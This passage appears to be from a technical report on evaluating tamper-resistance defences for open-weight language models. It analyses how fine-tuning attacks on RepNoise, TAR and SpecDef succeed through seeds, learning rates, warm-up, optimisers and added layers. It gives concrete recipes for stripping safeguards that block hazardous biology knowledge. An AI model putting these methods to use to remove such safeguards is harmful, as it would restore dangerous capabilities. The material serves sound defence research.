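In the attacks on RepNoise and TAR, results vary by chance mainly because of the order of the data. A training program normally shuffles the examples before it starts, so each run groups them into different batches and takes slightly different steps. A number called the random seed determines the shuffle, so using the same seed again gives the same order. The seed is not among the seven entries that describe an attack setting, so two runs can match on all seven and still end differently.

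### Five runs of the same attack

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues published a re-evaluation that measured how much the seed matters. They attacked the protected models that the RepNoise and TAR teams had released, keeping to each team's stated threat model. They began with the teams' own code, data and scoring, and ran each attack five times with different seeds. For RepNoise, the only change was to switch on shuffling. The original code had left it off and always took the model's most likely next token when generating answers, so every repeat gave an identical result.

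Qi and colleagues reproduced the published RepNoise results with shuffling off. When they turned shuffling on, the published results fell within the range of their five runs, but that range was wide. At learning rates of 0.00006 and 0.00008, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama model after the same attack. They report no such match at the lowest rate, 0.00003.

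A re-evaluation of TAR repeated three attacks from the original evaluation, using five seeds for each. All three ran for 1,000 steps at the same learning rate and differed only in batch size and warm-up. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the re-evaluation, the best run of each attack raised the score from about 25% to more than 60%. The undefended model scores about 70%.

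Lucky guessing can't explain a jump of that size. The biology test has 1,273 questions, so a model that guesses has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1273}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 percentage points. A rise of 35 points means that the attacked model really did answer far more questions correctly.

Neither team had published a wrong number. Each had published one draw from a wide distribution, and that draw happened to favour the defence.

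### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose one run of an attack succeeds with probability $p$, and that each run uses a fresh seed. The probability of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 30%, a developer who runs the attack once has a 70% chance of seeing the safeguard hold. An attacker who runs it five times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. The two will probably reach opposite conclusions about the same attack setting.

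If each run succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ runs on average to succeed once, or about 3.3 runs when $p$ is 30%. If each run lasts 1,000 steps, that is about 3,300 steps, only about three times as many as for an attack that works on every run.

This assumes the attacker can recognise a success. That is easy when success means a high score on a public multiple-choice test, and harder when it means reliable help with a real laboratory task. Still, an attacker can ask each version of the model questions whose answers they already know, then keep the version that answers best.

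A handful of failed runs is weak evidence for the defence. If an attack has a 45% chance of success, five runs will still all fail about 5% of the time. Five failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence. To rule out a success rate of 10%, a tester needs 29 failures in a row.

### A fault that hid the variation

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data. They found that their first evaluation had missed this because a widely used software library, which fed the examples to the training program, was replacing the seed they had set with its own default.

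Because of this fault, the test attacks presented their data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during TAR's training, so in this respect the defence was tested on conditions it had trained against. Qi and colleagues found that the fault removed the randomness from the order of the data. A tester who set five different seeds could therefore have got the same order five times and wrongly concluded that the result was stable. Qi and colleagues got around the problem by shuffling the dataset themselves before passing it to the library.

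With the fault corrected, Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack five times. In all five runs the attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps, and after that the runs diverged. They found the same stability up to 500 steps for nearly all their other attacks. Their revised evaluation therefore stops at 500 steps, with three seeds per attack. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

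The narrower claim has better support than the old one because the seeds now work, but three runs are still few. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance ($0.7^3$) of failing all three times. The revised paper also reports the average of the three runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best. If three runs ended at 25%, 25% and 70%, the paper would report 40%, but the attacker would have a model that scores 70%.

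### The same settings in different software

Two training programs can carry out the same attack settings differently. Rosati and colleagues attacked RepNoise with a program they had written themselves. Qi and colleagues repeated those attacks on the same protected model, with the same data and settings, but used a standard program, the SFT Trainer from the AI company Hugging Face. The attacks became more consistent and more successful, and left the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended one.

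They also found a mistake in the original program that probably weakened its attacks. The examples in a batch have different lengths, so a program pads the short ones with blank tokens. The original program computed the loss on the question, the harmful answer and the padding, so part of each training step went into teaching the model to predict questions and blanks. Qi and colleagues computed the loss only on the answers.

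The training program may not account for all of the change in results. Qi and colleagues write that only the training program differed, but their appendix also describes a change in how the model generated answers for scoring. The original code always took the most likely token, while theirs sampled with some randomness. They applied the new procedure to the undefended model too, so the finding that RepNoise did no better than no defence still stands.

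Another flaw in the original evaluation mattered less. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data that both the defence and the attack had trained on. Such an overlap could help either side, so its effect is hard to predict. Qi and colleagues therefore built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between them or with the defence's training data. The attacked RepNoise model still showed no significant difference from the undefended one.

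Attacks on TAR also became steadier and more successful with the Hugging Face program, and a change to the learning-rate schedule made them steadier still. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers test their defences with attack software that many people already use and have checked. Mistakes in attack code tend to weaken the attack, which can lead a paper to report that a defence is robust. Developers easily miss these mistakes because they hope for that result, whereas they would look for the cause if the defence performed badly.

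### How the test reads an answer

The measured result can change even when the weights stay the same. The first TAR model's score rose from about 25% to above 45%, as described earlier, after two simultaneous changes, adding the chat format and reading the full written answers. Qi and colleagues also varied the prompt alone, adding the chat format, a marker that signals the beginning of a text, or both. In these tests, they always took the answer from the probabilities of the four letters.

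| Prompt | Undefended model | First TAR model | Replacement TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| With opening marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| With chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| With both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

The opening marker alone raised the first TAR model's score by almost 16 points. If a claim's harmfulness threshold $h$ is 35%, that model passes with the plain question but fails with the marker before any attack begins, so the measured effort would be zero steps.

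The undefended model's score was wrong in the other direction. It fell by about 21 points when the prompt had both additions, although the model had lost no knowledge. In the chat format, a model often begins with a sentence instead of a letter, so the probabilities of the four letters at the first position are a poor guide to its answer. A careless tester could mistake this drop for successful unlearning.

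To avoid this problem, Qi and colleagues had people pick out the chosen letter from the first TAR model's full written answers, and had the language model GPT-4o do the same separately. They counted answers without a definite choice as wrong, so even a score above 45% may understate the model's knowledge.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to their training data. In the first version, the text used for TAR's retain loss was supposed to be harmless, but it contained a good deal of the biology that the defence was meant to remove, so the retain loss helped preserve that knowledge. They cleaned the data, trained again with the same method and settings, and released a replacement.

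The replacement TAR model scored between 24% and 28% with all four prompts, and the chat format with full written answers no longer raised its score. But Qi and colleagues broke this model by repeating attacks with different seeds, and it also gave garbled answers to many harmless questions about biology.

### What an average leaves out

The main results table in the TAR paper reports each defence's resistance to attack as a single number, the average WMDP-Bio score over all the attacks. The original evaluation used 28 attacks, and Qi and colleagues point out that only two used LoRA, which defeats TAR. The strongest type of attack therefore had a weight of one fourteenth in the average.

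An invented example shows how little two successes can move such a number. Suppose 26 attacks leave the score at 25%, exactly what guessing would give, and two raise it to 60%. The average is

$$\frac{26 \times 25 + 2 \times 60}{28} = 27.5$$

An attacker who uses either of the two successful attacks gets a model that scores 60%, but a reader who sees 27.5% will reasonably think that the defence works.

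The average also depends on which attacks the testers chose to include. If they add another 28 attacks that all fail, the average drops to 26.25%, although the model is no safer. If half of the original 28 had been low-rank attacks that reached 60%, the average would have been 42.5%. The best attack reaches 60% in all three sets of attacks.

LoRA makes up two of the 26 attacks in the revised evaluation, and the average score after attack is 35.2%. The average would be about the same if every attack ended at 35.2%, which would be a fairly good result for the defence, or if five attacks restored the score completely, to 70.5%, and the other 21 ended at about 27%. Tamirisa and colleagues publish a separate result for each attack, so readers can find the defence's failures there, but not from the main table alone.

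### When to use the average and when to use the worst case

Reporting averages is reasonable, partly because most people who fine-tune a model are not attacking it, and the usual outcome matters more to them than the worst one. An average can also reflect how much effort an attack takes. If two of 28 attacks work and an attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes on average at attempt $(28+1)/(2+1)$, or about 9.7. A defence that raises the number of attempts needed from one to about ten has some value. Qi and colleagues accept that a defence may be valuable because it makes attacks harder on average, even if it gives no protection in the worst case.

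TAR's average doesn't support either of these claims very well. Ordinary users rarely train on collections of hazardous biology, so the 28 attacks don't represent what they do. The attacks aren't a random sample of what attackers do, either. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of them early in the project and added others that had broken earlier versions of the defence. Real attackers also don't choose at random, since anyone who has read that LoRA defeats TAR can start with LoRA.

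The average is more useful for comparing defences, which can help researchers see whether they are making progress. TAR's average was far lower than those of earlier methods under the same attacks. This is good evidence that TAR resists more of those attacks.

A claim that no attacker within a stated budget can remove the safeguard should be judged by the worst result, since one success within that budget refutes it, even if the other 27 attacks failed. The same applies to repeated runs of one attack. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst outcome over several seeds, because a defender can't control which seed an attacker uses.

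The drawback of reporting the worst result is that it depends on how hard the testers looked. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that reported success rises with the number of attempts counted, and cautions that a full search may overstate the strength of a single attack. Reporting the worst result can also penalise careful developers. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, a developer who runs it once will probably report that the defence held, while one who runs it 20 times will almost certainly report that it failed. Readers can compare the two worst-case figures only if both developers report how many runs they made, and preferably the result of each.

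## Learning rates and optimisers

Changing the learning rate can alter the result of an attack much more than changing the seed. In their 2026 paper on SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues attacked a TAR-protected model at five learning rates. The model had barely recovered after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but recovered in about 66 steps at the highest. Both attacks started from the same weights, so no single number of steps describes how hard this model is to attack. The number depends on both the model and the optimiser, because the shape of the loss limits how far each step can safely go.

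### Curvature and the largest safe step

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weights, and curvature is how fast that slope changes as the weights move. Take a model with a single weight $x$ and the loss $\tfrac{L}{2}x^2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. The slope is $Lx$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta L x_t = (1 - \eta L)\,x_t$$

With $L = 10$ and a starting point of $x = 1$, a learning rate of 0.1 lands exactly on the minimum. A rate of 0.15 overshoots to −0.5, which is still closer to the minimum. A rate of 0.25 overshoots to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, and training diverges. The best rate is $1/L$, and any rate above $2/L$ increases the loss at every step.

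In a real model, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The smoothness constant $L$ covers all of them at once. It is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta') \rVert \le L\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

holds for any two settings of the weights, so moving the weights a distance $d$ can change the gradient by at most $Ld$. This gives a guarantee for one step along the gradient $g$:

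$$\mathcal{L}(\theta - \eta g) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \eta\left(1 - \tfrac{L\eta}{2}\right)\lVert g \rVert^2$$

The guaranteed improvement is largest at $\eta = 1/L$ and vanishes at $2/L$.

A large $L$ slows training because the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for all the others. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A rate of 0.01 suits the sharp direction, but in the flat one each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance to the minimum, so covering 99% of the starting distance takes 459 steps. If the sharp curvature rises to 10,000, the rate has to fall to 0.0001, and covering the same distance takes about 46,000 steps.

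### How steps grow with curvature

Attackers can do better than plain gradient descent. Nesterov's accelerated method carries part of each step's movement over into the next, and no method that uses only gradients has a better worst-case guarantee. Rosati and colleagues therefore use it as the attacker's best case. If the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl, with no false bottoms), the method is sure to get within $\epsilon$ of the minimum once the number of steps $k$ satisfies

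$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

where $\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert$ is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. With a distance of 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 and an $L$ of 100, that is $\sqrt{10{,}000} - 1 = 99$ steps. Raising $L$ a hundredfold, to 10,000, gives 999 steps, about ten times as many. For plain gradient descent on a loss that need not be convex, their bound grows with the square of $L$.

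A defender could also try to increase the distance, or to trap the attacker in a bad local minimum. Rosati and colleagues think neither is promising, because fine-tuning usually starts close to a good solution, and bad minima are rare in large networks and hard to find. The defender's remaining option is to change the curvature of the loss.

The bounds are of limited use to a defender because they give a number of steps that is always enough, not a number below which no attack can succeed. An attack on a particular model may need far fewer steps. The bounds also assume convex losses, which language models don't have, and don't cover AdamW, which attackers mostly use. The theory explains why curvature matters, but only experiments can show whether a given defence slows a given attack.

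### One table, five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences by full fine-tuning with AdamW. They trained on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested on the remaining 255. A run stopped when the model scored above 60% or its perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a doubling means the attack has damaged the model. The table shows the average number of steps to reach 60% over three seeds, for some of the defences and four of the five learning rates. ELM, NPO and GradDiff are unlearning methods.

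| Model | Score before attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | Not reached (51%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 23% | Not reached (44%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
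| TAR | 29% | Not reached (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 41% | No result | No result | Not reached (48%) | 126 |

Where this table has "not reached", the original has 510, which is the number of steps in the whole run. A reader could mistake it for a recovery time. At six questions per step, one pass through the 1,020 questions takes 170 steps, and the attack made three passes. The percentage in brackets is the score when the run ended.

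The TAR model's score rose from 29.0% to 30.7% in those 510 steps at the lowest learning rate. On a test of 255 questions, that is about four more correct answers, well within chance. The run probably ended before the weights had moved far enough for the attack to work. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so the sum of the learning rates over a run is a rough ceiling on how far a weight can travel. In these runs, the learning rate rose for the first tenth of the schedule and then declined. If the decline was linear to zero, the TAR model reached 60% after a total of between 0.0004 and 0.0005 at each of the three middle rates. All 510 steps at the lowest rate add up to only about 0.00026.

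A developer who tested only at the lowest rate would have concluded that TAR blocks recovery completely. Six other defences would also have passed, and only ELM and a method called RR would have failed. At a learning rate of 0.00001, all nine defences applied to Llama failed within about 70 steps. The undefended model needed 20 steps at that rate and the TAR model 66, so TAR slowed the attack by a factor of three, which is a much weaker result than stopping it.

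The 60% threshold affects these results too. At the lowest learning rate, the RMU model finished at 56%, which counts as unrecovered even though it is above the undefended model's starting score of 48%. With a 50% threshold, both RMU and NPO would have failed at every learning rate.

GradDiff's mean of 223 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005 is also misleading, because no run took close to that many. The standard deviation across its three runs was 248, which fits two runs that recovered in about 80 steps and one that reached the cut-off.

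The same pattern appeared when Rosati and colleagues trained models to answer harmful questions from BeaverTails, the attack RepNoise was built to resist. At the lowest learning rate, the classifier flagged only 10% of the RepNoise model's answers as harmful after 2,597 steps. At the highest, the share flagged passed 60% in 63 steps, compared with 40 steps for the undefended model.

These results are better evidence about learning rates than about whether the models recovered biology knowledge. The attacks trained the models on questions from the same benchmark used to test them, so the models could improve partly by learning how to answer such questions. Even the undefended model, which had no missing knowledge to recover, went from 48% to above 60% in as few as ten steps.

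That caution applies especially to the model O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, since their claim concerned further training on biothreat-related text. The model resisted for 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, but when Rosati and colleagues increased the batch to 160 questions at the same rate, the model passed 60% in around 200 steps. The second run took fewer steps but much more computation, because it processed about 32,000 questions, counting repeats, compared with 3,060 in the failed run.

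### TAR's unstable first steps

The learning rate also changes within a run, and TAR is sensitive to how the run begins. Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss for two of the original test attacks that TAR still partly resisted. In both, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps, and the gradients were extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspected that these steps changed the weights so much that the model broke.

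If so, raising the learning rate more gradually should weaken the defence. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up from 30 steps to 100, which cut the learning rate during the first 30 steps to 30% of its previous value, and let the rate decay after the warm-up. They kept the data, peak rate, optimiser, batch size and number of steps the same. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack consistently recovered most of the model's WMDP-Bio score.

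Qi and colleagues changed both the warm-up and the decay, but the decay begins only after the warm-up, so it can't explain why the early spike went away. The exact mechanism is less certain. They write only that TAR "may rely" on this instability, and AdamW complicates their account because it limits the size of the first update however large the gradient is. Sharp curvature at the starting point could also produce the spike, since even an ordinary step would then overshoot. A longer warm-up helps in either case.

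This weakness is unsurprising given how TAR trains models. None of the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues simulated had a learning-rate warm-up, so a model that broke when an attack started at the full learning rate would have done well in training.

In their attacks, Rosati and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over about the first 51 steps and capped the size of the gradient. This may partly explain why TAR lasted only 66 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, when it had withstood many 500-step attacks at 0.00002 in its own evaluation. The training data also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

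### Making the loss steep on purpose

SpecDef is designed to make every usable learning rate too high. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by weight matrices, which stretch some directions more than others. The stretch factors of a matrix are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a number $\alpha$, such as 10,000. Next to each of these matrices, it inserts a new layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. The two changes cancel, so the model's outputs stay the same.

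A model with one weight shows why this makes training difficult. Suppose the model computes $y = 2x$, the input is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature with respect to the weight is 1, so training is stable at any learning rate below 2. Splitting the weight into two factors, $a$ = 20,000 and $b$ = 0.0001, gives $y = b \times a \times x$. The output is still $2x$, but the curvature with respect to $b$ is $a^2$, or 400 million, so training is stable only at learning rates below about 0.000000005.

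An attacker could in principle keep training stable by using a tiny learning rate, but Rosati and colleagues observe that many language models learn nothing below about 0.000001 because the updates are too small to have any effect. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the highest stable rate is lower than the lowest useful one, so no rate works.

In the main test, with $\alpha$ at 10,000, SpecDef doubled the model's perplexity within about ten steps at all five learning rates and with every seed. Before any attack, scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than about one point, even with $\alpha$ at a billion. The method needs no training and took under 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion parameters. Its main drawback is that it blocks all fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning.

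A small $\alpha$ instead makes training faster. When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to the earlier defences with $\alpha$ at only 10, RMU went from no recovery in 510 steps to recovery in 23. TAR runs ended after 70 steps on average, though at least one broke the model. A moderately steeper loss increases the effect of each step, as a higher learning rate would, and earlier attacks on these models had used too low a rate.

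The five rates in the main test span the range in which an undefended model learns. SpecDef should push the usable range lower, so an attacker would also want to try lower rates. The language-model tables don't include any, but a separate experiment on an image generator does. Its developers had erased Van Gogh's style, and the attacker tried to restore it with LoRA. The table compares SpecDef with IMMA, an earlier defence for image generators. The score measures how much less the attacked model's pictures resemble the erased style than they would with neither defence, so 0% means the defence made no difference.

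| Learning rate | IMMA | SpecDef, $\alpha$ = 10,000 | SpecDef, $\alpha$ = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6% | 69% | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 7% | 44% | 77% |
| 0.00001 | 61% | 33% | 77% |
| 0.000001 | 52% | −8% | 50% |
| 0.0000001 | 55% | −9% | 39% |

At a learning rate of 0.0001, SpecDef looks far better than IMMA. At 0.000001, SpecDef with $\alpha$ at 10,000 appears to give no protection, while IMMA looks strong, probably because so low a rate barely trains even an ordinary model. SpecDef with $\alpha$ at a million protected the model at every rate tested. The theory predicts this pattern, so anyone making a claim for SpecDef has to report both $\alpha$ and the lowest learning rate tested.

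### Optimisers that take curvature into account

Some optimisers estimate curvature and take shorter steps in sharp directions and longer ones in flat directions. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, dividing each component of the gradient by its own curvature reaches the minimum in one step, however large $L$ is. High curvature alone should not stop an attacker who can make this adjustment.

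Rosati and colleagues answer that the correction works only while the curvature stays roughly constant as the weights move. Newton's method uses the exact curvature, but its speed depends on how fast the curvature changes, which SpecDef often increases too. Computing the exact curvature also takes too much computation for models with billions of weights. Sophia and AdaHessian are practical methods that estimate curvature for each weight separately, but SpecDef puts most of the new curvature into interactions between weights in different layers. Muon evens out each matrix's update across directions, but its convergence guarantee still depends on $L$.

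They tried Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon on a SpecDef model, at three learning rates each. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, every Sophia run broke the model, as did every AdaHessian run at two of the three rates. Muon succeeded, and at its highest rate it reached 62% on WMDP-Bio in 140 steps on average, less than half the 316 steps it needed without SpecDef. Every Muon run broke the model only when $\alpha$ was 100,000.

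A more thorough search used a toy problem, in which a tiny network sorts 200 points into two interlocking spirals. It tried 158 settings across six optimisers, once before SpecDef and once after, and compared each optimiser's best results. Accuracy fell from 84% to 62% with KFAC, a curvature-aware method, and from 81% to 65% with Adam, where guessing would give 50%. Newton's method scored about 62% both times, so its poor result after SpecDef is weak evidence of SpecDef's effect.

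The earlier defences did worse against these optimisers. The next table shows how many steps each optimiser took, on average, to bring a model to 60% on WMDP-Bio without breaking it, using the lowest average across the learning rates tested.

| Model | AdamW | Sophia | AdaHessian | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 10 | 16 | 56 | 190 |
| RepNoise | 30 | 30 | 45 | 410 |
| RMU | 23 | 46 | 70 | Average fell short (58%) |
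| GradDiff | 50 | 73 | 313 | Not reached |
| TAR | 66 | 86 | Model broke | Not reached |

With each optimiser at its best tested learning rate, AdamW undid these defences at least as fast as Sophia and AdaHessian in every row. Rosati and colleagues say that Sophia and AdaHessian often undo them more effectively than Adam, which is true at some shared learning rates. At 0.000005, for example, Sophia needed 86 steps against TAR and AdamW needed 126. But the same learning rate produces steps of different sizes in different optimisers, so a comparison at one shared rate doesn't separate the effect of the optimiser from the effect of the rate.

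TAR's row shows how much the choice of optimiser can matter. A tester who used only Muon and AdaHessian would have found no successful attack on TAR. However, Muon was slow even against the undefended model and worked best at the highest rate tested, so its rates were probably too low. Three rates per optimiser are too few to establish that TAR resists Muon.

### What an informed attacker can undo

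As mentioned earlier, Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can undo SpecDef by enlarging the model. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in any of the model's $n$ weight matrices. By adding at most $(k-1)\,n$ linear layers, the attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

$$M^{1/k}$$

without changing the outputs. This works because a large stretch is a product of smaller ones. A stretch of 1,000,000 can become two of 1,000, three of 100 or six of 10. The model grows in proportion to $k$, so the attacker pays a linear price. The defender's advantage grows much more slowly than $\alpha$. Squaring the stretch, from a million to a trillion, only doubles the number of layers needed to get back to 10.

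The experiments agree with the theorem. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with one altered matrix, three extra layers were enough to undo an $\alpha$ of a billion, and the attack then took 30 steps. On a much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, the researchers altered every layer they could. With $\alpha$ at 10 million, the attacker needed about ten times as many parameters. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which many home computers could handle. A tenfold increase in the size of an 8-billion-parameter model would be a serious obstacle for an individual, though not for a well-funded group.

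The theorem gives an amount of effort that is sufficient for an attack, but an easier attack may exist. One does exist for SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge the inserted layers with their neighbours, which would restore the original matrices with no increase in size. They did not try to hide the layers because, by the theorem, an attacker could defeat a hidden version anyway.

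The proof assumes a standard feed-forward network, inputs of limited size, and activation functions (the non-linear operations between layers) with bounded slope and curvature. Under those conditions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so any defence that raises it this way must leave large singular values that the attacker can split up. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to modern language models under mild further assumptions. The result also assumes that the attacker knows about the manipulation and has the resources to use the larger model.

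The theorem doesn't cover defences that work in other ways. Rosati and colleagues found that the weights of TAR, RepNoise and other earlier defences have singular values close to those of the undefended model. They think these methods instead create flat regions where the gradient on harmful data is small, and say their framework does not rule out such methods as a class. Elsewhere they write that any method that maximises training time on unsafe objectives is open to their attack, which is a broader claim than they prove. The theorem also doesn't apply to data filtering, where the obstacle is the model's missing knowledge. The tests described above are a better reason to doubt the earlier defences than the theorem is.

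### How wide to search, and what searching costs

Testers should lower the learning rate until the model learns nothing and raise it until the model breaks. They have to find these limits on the protected model, since a defence can shift them, as SpecDef does. The undefended model is still needed as a control, because a rate at which it learns nothing provides no evidence about the defence. This is why the filtered model has no results at the lower rates.

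Random sampling across a wide range of learning rates can find one that works in a few runs, unless the working range is narrow. The automated search by Hossain and colleagues draws learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The rates that recovered the TAR model's score, from 0.000005 to 0.00003, make up 26% of that scale. If recovery depended only on the learning rate, ten independent random draws would all miss this range 5% of the time. If the working rates covered only a thirtieth of the scale, even forty draws would all miss them 26% of the time. The search also uses AdamW throughout, so it can't find a weakness that appears only with another optimiser.

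Searching for a learning rate that works adds to an attacker's effort. Running all five of Rosati and colleagues' learning rates against TAR once takes about 844 steps on average, nearly 13 times the 66 steps of the best run. With three seeds, the total is about 2,500 steps. This is still cheap, since Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may cost tens of dollars. An attacker who began with the highest rate that the undefended model tolerates would probably have succeeded on the first run.

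A defence would protect more if few training settings could break it. If one setting in thirty succeeds and each run lasts 500 steps, a random search takes 15,000 steps on average. Trying every combination in a grid of 20,000 settings would take 10 million steps. Attackers can narrow the search, though. Most protected models are modified versions of public ones, so good starting settings are already known, and attackers can use the loss curve of a failed run to decide what to change, as Qi and colleagues did with the early spike.

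## How long the attacker trains

A developer who claims that a safeguard resists 500 training steps chooses that number before release, but an attacker doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. They can train for 500 steps, check the result, and continue from the saved weights if it isn't good enough. Too much training can damage the model, but an attacker who saves copies along the way can go back to an earlier one.

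### Recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the length of an attack by when it succeeds. For a stated attack $a$ on a model $\theta$, the recovery time is the first step at which the loss on the attack data falls to a chosen threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\tau(\theta; a) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

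The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random factors, such as the order of the data. If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite. The recovery time for a family of attacks is the shortest of any attack in it. If the family is the set of attacks the testers ran, its recovery time is the measured effort, counted in steps.

If a test ends at step 500 and the model hasn't recovered, the tester knows only that recovery takes more than 500 steps, which could mean 501 or never. Statisticians call such a result right-censored. The 500 in a claim like "resists 500 steps" is the length of the test, not a measurement of how much training the model can withstand.

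Testers can't properly average censored results because some of the values are missing, but they can still use the median if more than half of the runs recovered. The three GradDiff runs with the misleading mean of 223 steps would probably have a median of about 80 steps.

The definition also leaves out anything the attacker does before training starts. Rosati and colleagues show that rewriting a model's weights without changing its outputs can speed up or slow down recovery. In one experiment, this reversed which of two models, one filtered and one unfiltered, recovered faster. So even an exact recovery time applies only to one attack on one version of the weights and doesn't measure how much knowledge the model contains.

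### What a step contains

The amount of text in a step varies widely between attacks. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models for 10,000 steps, with 16 examples per step and up to 2,048 tokens per example, totaling 305 million tokens. Zloczower and colleagues ran attacks of 3,375 steps, with 8 examples per step and up to 512 tokens per example, or no more than 13.8 million tokens. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about three times as many steps, but at least 22 times as many tokens.

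Counting only training steps can also make compatible results look contradictory. For example, the filtered model in the SpecDef experiments failed after fewer steps than it had withstood earlier, because the later attack used much larger batches.

Tokens are a better unit for comparing attacks on the same model, though not a perfect one. Models split text into tokens differently, and some papers count all the text while others count only the answers the model trains on. A larger batch also uses more tokens per step without always making the step more effective. For models of different sizes, the amount of computation is a fairer comparison. A standard estimate for full fine-tuning is six floating-point operations per weight per token, which for the attack on the filtered models gives

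$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3.05 \times 10^8) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

Training a model with 70 billion weights on the same text would take about ten times as much computation. Casper and colleagues list the variety of metrics (tokens, steps, compute and effort) among the unsolved problems in evaluating these attacks. Readers can convert between most of these metrics if a paper gives the number of steps, the batch size and the number of tokens.

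### How long earlier attacks ran

O'Brien and colleagues collected the attack lengths from ten earlier papers that used fine-tuning to bring out hazardous biology knowledge. The table shows five of these papers, including those by Łucki and colleagues, by Deeb and Roger, and by Che and colleagues. The last column gives the number of examples processed, counting repeats, which is the number of steps times the batch size.

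| Attack | Most steps | Largest batch | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| Attack on the filtered models | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

Łucki and colleagues trained for six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues, but may have processed less than a twentieth as many examples. For the earlier papers, multiplying the number of steps in the longest run by the largest batch size gives an upper limit on the number of examples, because the two figures may come from different experiments.

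The table shows how long each attacker trained, which is different from how long the model resisted. Four of the ten earlier papers used at most 20 steps, and an attacker who succeeds that quickly has little reason to continue. O'Brien and colleagues note that some of the runs were much longer than a successful attack needed. They are right that nobody in their table tested a model for longer than they did, but their 10,000 steps is also the point where they chose to stop, after two passes through about 80,000 examples.

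### Developers' counts and outsiders' counts

Casper and colleagues describe a gap between developers' claims and outsiders' findings. The gap is hard to measure because developers report the length of training in examples, while outsiders report it in steps. Ten thousand examples take 10,000 steps at a batch size of 1 but only about 156 steps at a batch size of 64. Without the batch sizes, a reader can't tell how large the gap is, or whether there is one.

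TAR, at least, was undone with much less training than it withstood in its developers' evaluation. The developers' attacks ran for 500 steps at a batch size of 64, or 32,000 examples each. In the SpecDef experiments, outsiders undid it in 66 steps using 396 questions, about one-eighth as many steps and one-eightieth as many examples. The attack data also differed, but because the outsiders used smaller batches, comparing steps alone understates the gap.

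### Continuing the same attack

Most of these comparisons change several settings at once. In October 2026, Zloczower and colleagues published an experiment that isolates the length of training. They ran one fixed attack for much longer than many defence papers do and measured the model as it trained.

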